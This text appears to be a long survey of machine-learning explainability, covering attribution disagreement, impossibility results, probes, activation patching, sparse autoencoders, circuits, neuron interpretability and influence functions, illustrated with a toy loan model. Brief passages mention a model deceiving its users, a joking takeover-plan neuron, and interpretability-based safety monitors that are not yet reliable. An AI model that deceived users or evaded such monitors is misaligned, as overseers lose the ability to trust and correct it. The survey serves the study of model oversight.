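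Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with one query. A counterfactual also shows which change would alter the decision, a question on which scores can be very misleading. Raising x₁ by half a unit is the smallest single change that gets the loan approved, yet with the baseline (1, 1), x₁ scores 0, which an applicant could easily read as "changing x₁ won't help". But the counterfactual doesn't show how much x₁ contributed to the present output, or whether a very different change would also have worked. It also describes only the model, so an applicant who manipulates the form may get the loan and still be unable to repay it.

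### Six methods, one prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top input features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw numbers differed.

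The researchers then measured these kinds of disagreement for LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, a total of 15 pairs. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven input features, with labels from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. The methods appeared to agree more when the researchers counted how many of the top five features each pair shared. But any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so this measure could not fall below 60 per cent.

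The methods agreed less on text. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words. Most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position less than 10 per cent of the time. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

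In a separate online study, the researchers showed about 25 academics and practitioners conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the conflicts where it was an option. The study had no correct answer to compare the explanations with, so it can't show which methods were wrong, but it shows that a practitioner could get the explanation they wanted by trying several methods.

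### What complete and linear scores cannot show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a deeper objection, which would hold even if all the methods agreed. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if there are several baselines. It is linear if, in a model that simply adds up separate functions of each input feature, each feature's score is the one the method would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

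In a model of this kind, one of the functions might depend on income. Linearity lets us look at that function alone, and completeness then makes income's score equal to the function's value at the applicant's income minus its value at the baseline. The score doesn't determine the slope at the applicant's income. One function might rise from 0 at the baseline and still be rising when it reaches 4 at the applicant's income, while another might rise from 0 to 5 and be falling when it reaches 4 at the applicant's income. Income gets a score of 4 in both cases, but a pay rise would help the first applicant and hurt the second.

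The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds to one input feature near x, such as "rises" and "falls". The rule has a worst success rate over all models that fit the first description, and another over all models that fit the second. For any complete and linear method, these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x and that the class of models is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks typically are.

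The theorem shows that scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee a correct inference about the model's behaviour near x. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is not quite accurate because SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.

Trained models might rarely have the awkward shapes behind the worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained 10 networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples for each. One task was to tell from the score whether raising an input feature by up to 10 per cent of its range would increase the output more than lowering it. Another was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both. Plain gradients,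 SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image test was hard because each pixel counted as an input feature, and a single pixel usually has little effect.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. In the loan example, one would submit the same form with a range of incomes and look at the scores. This takes more computation than a single attribution if there are many input features, but it tests the claim directly.

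### The reply: different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, gave an account of why methods disagree. Han and Lakkaraju had also worked on the disagreement study. They proved that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which they call local function approximation: each finds the linear function g that best matches f over some neighbourhood of x. In symbols,

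g* = argmin_g E_{ξ∼Z} ℓ(f, g, x, ξ),

where ξ is a random perturbation, Z is the distribution it comes from and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ. Some match the outputs of f and others match its slopes.

The two small examples show the consequences. The table uses a baseline of zero throughout and, for LIME, halves the weight with each removal.

| Method | Altered inputs it uses | 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 2) | p + q − pq at (1, 1) |
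|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | points extremely close to x | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad | random points around x | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | the end of the line from baseline to x | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | copies with one entry removed | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | copies with entries removed, nearest ones first | 2 and 2 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Kernel SHAP | copies with entries removed, Shapley weights | 2 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
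| Integrated Gradients | the whole line from baseline to x | 2 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

All of these rows are correct. In the last column, the zeros mean that no small change and no single removal would affect the refusal, and the halves divide the effect of removing both problems. Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If f is not linear, any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood has an error in some other neighbourhood at least as large as the distance between f and the nearest linear function.

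This account fits the earlier measurements. Krishna and colleagues had found that on tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues found the same grouping in networks that predicted life expectancy and loan repayment. They also tested which methods best identified the unimportant input features. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced values with zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. A faithfulness test therefore favours methods that use the same kind of perturbation as the test, so it can't compare methods neutrally.

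The reply explains the disagreement well, but it is less reassuring for users, who must now choose a neighbourhood instead of a method. Someone who can't choose a method may not be able to choose a neighbourhood either. The reply also doesn't cover some well-known methods, such as guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. The impossibility result still holds, because a good fit along the line from the baseline to x need not be a good fit near x.

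### Work since 2022

Some researchers tried to remove the disagreement by changing how the model is trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) added agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, alongside accuracy, with an adjustable weight. This could be useful if it makes the model simpler near each input. But agreement alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since several methods can miss the same thing.

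*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further than Bilodeau and colleagues. It concludes that a single local explanation of a deep network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) provides no tangible information about the decision function unless one assumes the function is simple or the explanation is stable nearby. The small model shows why such an assumption helps. Someone who knows it is linear can divide the score of x₂ by its distance from the baseline and recover the slope everywhere. Without that knowledge, the same score is compatible with almost any behaviour nearby. The paper casts doubt on whether current methods could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act, and suggests supplying more than one explanation at one point.

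*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more accommodating. It traces the differences between methods to five choices: how to represent absence, which baseline to use, which path to follow, which perturbations count as local and, for methods that pass a score backwards through the network, what quantity to preserve. It argues that every method makes assumptions and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A reader who knows these choices can tell whether two studies measured the same thing. However, even with the choices reported, a score still doesn't reliably predict what happens when income rises, and repeated queries remain a safer way to find out.

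### Tokens in language models

For language models, the input features are usually tokens, and early results were encouraging. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a system that translated English into German, and the method attributed "Morgen" mostly to "morning". But every choice is harder for text than for a loan form. A token has no natural zero, and the all-zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues used as the baseline doesn't correspond to any word. Deleting a token can leave an ungrammatical sentence unlike anything in the training data. Researchers also have to define which output they are explaining, because a chatbot produces a long series of tokens, each with its own probability.

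*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on sentences from film reviews. Integrated Gradients gave the most stable results and highlighted words such as "wonderful". SHAP's results varied with the formatting and the background data, and attention rollout often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens. These results are weak evidence about current systems because the model was DistilBERT, a small network that Kancharla had trained to label sentences as positive or negative. The comparison also relied mostly on whether the highlighted words looked sensible, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

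Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both the artificial baseline and the deletion. Their score for a prompt token is

A = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)].

To calculate the denominator, the researchers put every token in the vocabulary into the position in turn and average the probabilities of the response, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to the substituted token given the rest of the prompt. The method covers a whole response and requires only the model's output probabilities, which are easy to obtain when the model runs locally. The researchers applied it to eight models and seven prompts and make no claim about how a model reaches its response.

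The formula limits the score of any token that the rest of the prompt makes predictable. The original token is itself one of the substitutes, so if the rest of the prompt gives it a probability q, the denominator is at least q times the numerator, and A can't exceed log(1/q). A token that the context makes 90 per cent likely can therefore score at most about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), even if changing it would reverse the response. If a prompt mentions a drug allergy twice, for example, each mention may score close to zero because the other makes it predictable, which is the same problem as in the refusal network.

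## Explaining behaviour by the model's internal mechanics

Querying the bank's network can show how its score changes with a higher income, but not how the network computes that score. Explaining a behaviour by internal mechanics means identifying the components that produce it. These may be neurons, layers, internal features or, in language models, attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another.

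People often confuse three claims about components. Suppose the bank's engineers suspect that the network detects recent money trouble. The first claim, by far the easiest to find evidence for, is that the information is present, meaning that someone can work out from the activations whether an applicant has had such trouble. The second is that the network uses the information, meaning that changing this part of the activations changes the score. The third specifies the algorithm, for example that one neuron responds to late payments, another to a newly opened account, and a neuron in the next layer to the combination.

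### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a larger model's activations. They gather inputs for which they already know the property, run the large model on them and record the activations a at one layer. Then they fit a simple classifier, usually p = σ(w·a + b), where σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and check its accuracy on new inputs. The large model stays unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a cruder version, which averages the activations over many texts about cats and treats the line from zero to that average as the "cat" direction.

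In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. The concepts included the sentiment of a review, the language of a text and the topic of a news story. Each probe could read only one internal feature, the one whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept. The probes' accuracy was about 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

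A probe's above-chance accuracy shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. The small model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ provides an example. In the version with hidden units h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and output weights 1.5 and 0.5, a probe that computes h₁ − 3h₂ recovers the quantity 4x₂ − 2x₁ without error for every input. For (1, 2), where the hidden units are 3 and −1, it gives 6. If h₁ is raised by 1 and h₂ is lowered by 3, the probe gives 16, but the output stays at 1.5·4 + 0.5·(−4) = 4 because the quantity the probe measures has no effect on the prediction.

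A powerful probe can also compute a feature that the network does not. In the same network, (h₁² − h₂²)/4 equals x₁x₂, so a probe that can square numbers would find this product even though the network never multiplies the two input features. This is a good reason to keep probes linear.

### Activation patching: does the model use it?

Activation patching tests use by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and colleagues class it as causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. It takes three runs:

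1. In the clean run, the model processes an input that produces the behaviour, and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered input that doesn't produce the behaviour.
3. In the restored run, the model processes the altered input again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its stored clean value.

If the output returns towards its clean value, the component carries information that affects the output. The share of the change in output that it recovers is (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). The following results are for the small model, with x₂ set to 0 as the corruption.

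| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, input (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Corrupted, input (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h₁ restored | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| h₂ restored | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The corruption lowers the output by 2. Restoring h₁ raises it by 3, which is 150 per cent of the loss, and restoring h₂ lowers it by a further 1, or −50 per cent. The changes of 3 and −1 are x₂'s contributions to the original prediction through each hidden unit. They leave out x₁'s contributions because both inputs have the same x₁. The choice of corrupted input therefore matters here as much as the choice of baseline does for input scores.

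In 2022, Kevin Meng and others used this method on GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to find where it stores facts such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. They added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the activations of just layer 15, out of 48, at the last token of the name recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. This result doesn't explain how the network retrieves the fact there.

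Interactions cause the same trouble here as they do for input scores. Suppose the refusal network has one hidden unit for high debt and one for many late payments, and refuses if either is active. The clean applicant has both problems and the corrupted one has neither. Restoring either unit's clean value in the corrupted run brings the refusal back completely. But if the researcher instead overwrites one unit in the clean run with its corrupted value, the refusal stands. The debt unit therefore looks all-important under the first procedure and irrelevant under the second, because restoration tests whether a component is enough to produce the refusal, while overwriting tests whether it is necessary.

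Patching can also create activations that no real input would produce. The restored values (3, 1) in the table are harmless because the input (2, 1) produces them, but patched values in a large network may not match those from any real input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute on this point. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and others replied in 2024 that the explanations their own method found still allowed people to predict and control the model. Whether that reply is enough depends on whether the aim is to control the model or to explain how it normally works.

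### Sparse autoencoders: finding the units

A researcher who patches a network has to decide what to patch, and neurons long seemed a poor choice because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network has more internal features than neurons and stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations, so a single neuron takes part in many features. This works because only a few internal features are active at a time.

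A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder turns the activation vector a into a longer vector z = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU replaces negative entries with 0. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as â = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c, where each dⱼ is a learned direction and c is a constant. Training makes the average of

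‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

For example, let a = (3, 4), and let the list contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or 5 of (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct a exactly, so training favours the single direction. An engineer would then collect the loan applications on which that direction is most active and, if the applications had something in common, give the direction a label such as "recent money trouble". However, the training objective does not measure how the rest of the model uses a direction, so a direction can reduce the loss even if the later layers do not use it as a distinct feature.

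Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a good reconstruction means that the autoencoder has found the right directions. They built artificial activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known directions, of which about 20 were active at once, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When all the directions were equally common, TopK, which imposes a hard limit on the number of active entries, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the directions; one of them matched 3 out of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, which is more realistic, all four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

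Nobody knows the right directions in a real language model, so the researchers used four standard measures to compare trained autoencoders with versions they had kept partly random.

| Measure | What it tests | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | whether a short description predicts which texts activate an internal feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
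| Probing | whether one internal feature reveals a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | whether swapping internal features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test is a form of patching. The researchers transfer some internal features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

These results are less damaging than they look, because the baseline that came closest was only partly random. Its directions started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which kept their cosine similarity to the starting point at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to its start. Stricter baselines show that training has some benefit. With the directions completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58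 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With the encoder fixed at random instead, only about 30 per cent of the internal features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

The probing result is harder to answer. At one setting, completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With 73,728 internal features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the evaluation methods and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems right. Clearly beating the random versions would be better evidence for a new autoencoder than a high score alone.

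### Circuits: how the parts combine

Even a perfect list of internal features would describe the activations only one layer at a time. Barez and colleagues present circuits as the solution, because a circuit shows how components in different layers affect one another. The network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are neurons or other components and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph that links input to output and reproduces the behaviour of interest.

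To find a circuit, researchers choose a narrow behaviour and a set of inputs that produce it. They patch components or connections one by one, keep those with a large effect and discard the rest. They then run the circuit alone and measure the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's, which Méloux and colleagues call the circuit error. Finally, they work out what each part does. This step turns a claim about which parts the model uses into a claim about the algorithm they carry out, and it still relies heavily on human judgement.

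In the well-known paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied language models with at most two layers. They found "induction heads", which help a model continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a letter mentions "Ms Okafor" and later has "Ms" again, the model can use these heads to predict "Okafor". A head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head in the next layer gives most weight to the position whose record matches the current token, "Ms", and copies the token at that position, "Okafor". Induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers because the second step needs the result of the first.

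Larger models have more complicated circuits. In 2022, Kevin Wang and others traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect the name that occurs twice, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

An algorithm can take forms other than a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s in which Giles and others studied a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one symbol at a time. They sorted the network's activations into a small number of states and could then describe the whole network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves from state to state with each symbol.

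### Attribution graphs: one prompt through a substitute model

Most circuits explain a behaviour across many similar inputs, whereas an attribution graph traces the computation for a single prompt. It does so in a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret than the original's.

The substitute is usually built from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Both use only a few active internal features at a time, but a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder learns to produce a block's output from the block's input and can therefore replace the block. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced every part of GPT-2 with transcoders. It used one kind for the blocks of neurons, a second for the part of attention that determines which tokens affect which, and a third for the part that determines what information they pass on.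 The second kind had only about 10 to 20 active features per token, few enough for a person to look through.

The researcher then runs the prompt through the substitute and notes which internal features are active. The researcher scores each connection by multiplying the activation at its start by the connection's strength. Removing the connections with small scores leaves a graph that leads from the prompt's tokens through internal features to the output. For the small model at (1, 2), the graph would show x₂ contributing 2 to h₁ and −2 to h₂, which the output weights would turn into 3 and −1.

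Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic published the best-known graphs in 2025, for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to internal features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

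The swap was essential because a graph on its own describes the substitute rather than the original model. For the small model, a substitute built directly from x₁ and x₂ would match every output, but its graph would contain no negative contribution. Changing the original model's activations can at least test particular steps in a graph.

### Several correct explanations of one network

Rebuilding the small model from x₁ and x₂ changed its component scores from 4.5 and −0.5 to 2 and 2. The scores can change in the same way within a single network. Instead of the neurons h₁ and h₂, an analyst might treat two directions as the components: (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals x₁, and (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equals x₂. The output is twice the first plus the second, so the contributions are again 2 and 2. An analyst using neurons would report that one component pushed the prediction down, while an analyst using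 these directions would report that both pushed it up equally. Removing the components from the activations confirms both reports. Most networks apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which is some reason to prefer neurons. The small model has no such function, so there are no grounds for preferring either choice.

Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. A mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network takes and where in the network they happen.

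The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers listed every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign a logical step to each neuron in a circuit so that the neuron's activations always matched the step's output. On average, a circuit had 535.8 such assignments, which makes about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

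They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which take an intermediate value from the run on one input, insert it into the run on another, and check that the network's output changes exactly as the algorithm's would. This is activation patching with the result predicted in advance, and it is among the strictest tests in the field. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

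Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, presumably because less of the network was idle. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

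Some of these numbers overstate the problem. The count of 85 includes every circuit that works, so a circuit and the same circuit with a superfluous connection count as two. Many of the differences between explanations may be just as uninteresting. Large models trained on rich data may also allow fewer alternative explanations, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who believes this needs to show it. The two algorithms are more worrying than the totals because they describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation, and the usual tests can't distinguish between them.

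When several explanations fit the same behaviour, a researcher who only wants to predict or steer the model can accept any that works, and Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable. It works less well for someone who wants to know, for example, whether a model is deceiving its users, because one explanation might include a step that represents the deception and another might not. Preferring the simplest explanation failed to single out one candidate in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm because it needs one more neuron than its rival. They suggest stricter tests, including a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

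### Neurons reconsidered

In October 2026, the choice of components became a public dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable after all and that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata had helped to collect that evidence, including the neuron for cats and cars. On the new reading, this neuron responds to a V shape that a cat's face and the front of a car share. Such reinterpretations are easy to make up after the fact, so they should be judged by whether they predict anything new. This one does quite well, since the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

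Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In this account, much of what looked like a mixture of unrelated concepts grew from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also attributes the confusing last layer of Inception v1 to the model's architecture. With ordinary later improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

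Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. An earlier project had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the new 90 per cent are not directly comparable. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the earlier project, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Even there, some of the increase comes from changes in the tools and the standard of judgement.

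Other work supports this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, described neurons as sparse, predictable and concisely describable.

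Most earlier work had classified neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study also from November, instead looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of a Gospel. The questions are on unrelated topics, but the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so explaining even one fact may require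 citing many of them.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by Cammarata's essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought its definition of a single meaning too loose. Nanda also worries about completeness. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks. The same problem applies to the refusal network, where labels for the debt unit and the late-payments unit don't show whether the network refuses applicants with either problem or only those with both. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, cites two more sceptics. Chris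 Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. If neurons were readable, researchers would not need to train a second network before studying the first, and some of the doubts about sparse autoencoders would no longer apply. Researchers would still have to trace how millions of neurons combine, and several algorithms might fit what they find.

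### Translating activations into text

Some researchers no longer expect to finish that work soon. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving feasible.

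A text readout works like a probe without a fixed list of answers. It passes the activations to a language model, which returns a description in words. A probe for money trouble can only estimate how likely money trouble is, but a description may include something nobody had thought to test for, which is an advantage when the aim is to notice unexpected behaviour.

These descriptions share the weaknesses of probes. A description may report information that is present but doesn't affect the output, like the quantity 4x₂ − 2x₁ in the small model. The language model that writes it may also fill gaps with whatever sounds likely, making the description plausible but not faithful. Patching can partly check a description. If it reports that the network has detected recent money trouble, changing the activations so that the description no longer reports this should also change the score. Anthropic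 already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

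## Tracing behaviour to the training data

Even a complete account of how the bank's network computes its score would leave open why training produced that network and not another. Data attribution looks for the answer in the training examples. Its central idea is influence, which is a counterfactual. The influence of a training example z on an output is the difference between what the model returns now and what it would have returned if training had gone ahead without z:

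influence of z = f(x; trained on D) − f(x; trained on D without z),

where D is the training set. A positive influence means that the example raised the output. A milder version of the question keeps the example but changes its weight, for instance by counting its loss half as much as the others.

### Similarity, provenance and memorisation

The training examples most similar to an input are not always the ones responsible for the output, as Koh and Liang (2017) showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For one test image of a 7, many of the training images that lowered the model's confidence in the answer were also 7s, because in the model's terms they were very unlike the test image. In a network that separated dogs from fish, some of the images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were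 photographs of dogs.

Provenance links a statement to the source it came from. In *DataDignity* (2026), researchers fine-tuned nine open-weight language models on fabricated articles, so they knew which articles each model had been trained on before trying to match its answers to them. A correct match identifies a source, but that source may have had little influence on the answer. For example, if five articles state the same invented fact, removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the model's answer.

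Memorisation concerns a training example's effect on the model's output for that same example. If a phone number appears on only one web page, and a language model can complete the number only when that page is in the training set, the model has memorised it. Koh and Liang's formula can estimate this self-influence, but an example with high self-influence may have little effect on the model's other outputs.

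### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. In the small model, removing one example leaves only one other, which infinitely many pairs of weights fit exactly. The calculation below uses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is the pair gradient descent reaches if both weights start at 0.

- Without A, only w₁ + w₂ = 3 remains, so the weights are 1.5 and 1.5. The prediction for (1, 2) is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, and A's influence is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5.
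- Without B, the weights are 2 and 0. The prediction is 2, and B's influence is 4 − 2 = 2.

The representer decomposition gave A a score of +1 and B a score of 3. Two methods from the same group therefore give opposite answers about whether A raised or lowered the prediction. The decomposition describes the finished model, in which the weights are 1 times A plus 1 times B. Retraining without A raises B's multiplier from 1 to 1.5 and its contribution from 3 to 4.5, which more than makes up for the loss of A's contribution of 1.

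A also shows how influence differs from memorisation. Without A, the model would return 1.5 instead of 2 for A's own input, so A's self-influence is +0.5, while its influence on the new input is −0.5.

The methods below try to avoid the cost of retraining the bank's network once for every past loan.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the slopes of the loss at the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning. If there are n training examples, removing z changes the loss on a new example z′ by approximately

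(1/n) · ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Reading from the right:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the parameters. It shows how strongly, and in which direction, the example still pulls on the finished model.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into a change in the parameters. The change is large in directions where the other examples offer little resistance.
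- ∇L(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the new example, which converts the change in the parameters into a change in that loss. Putting the gradient of the output in its place gives the effect on the output.
- The factor 1/n is the share of the total weight that z had.

Koh and Liang tested the influence formula with terms left out. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a 7, although some did not. Without the training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well.

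The small model fits both its examples exactly, so ∇L(z) is zero for each, and the formula gives A and B an influence of 0. This is correct for reducing an example's weight without removing the example. Cutting A's weight to a half, or even a hundredth, changes nothing, because the model weights 2 and 1 still fit both examples. The prediction changes to 4.5 only when A is removed completely.

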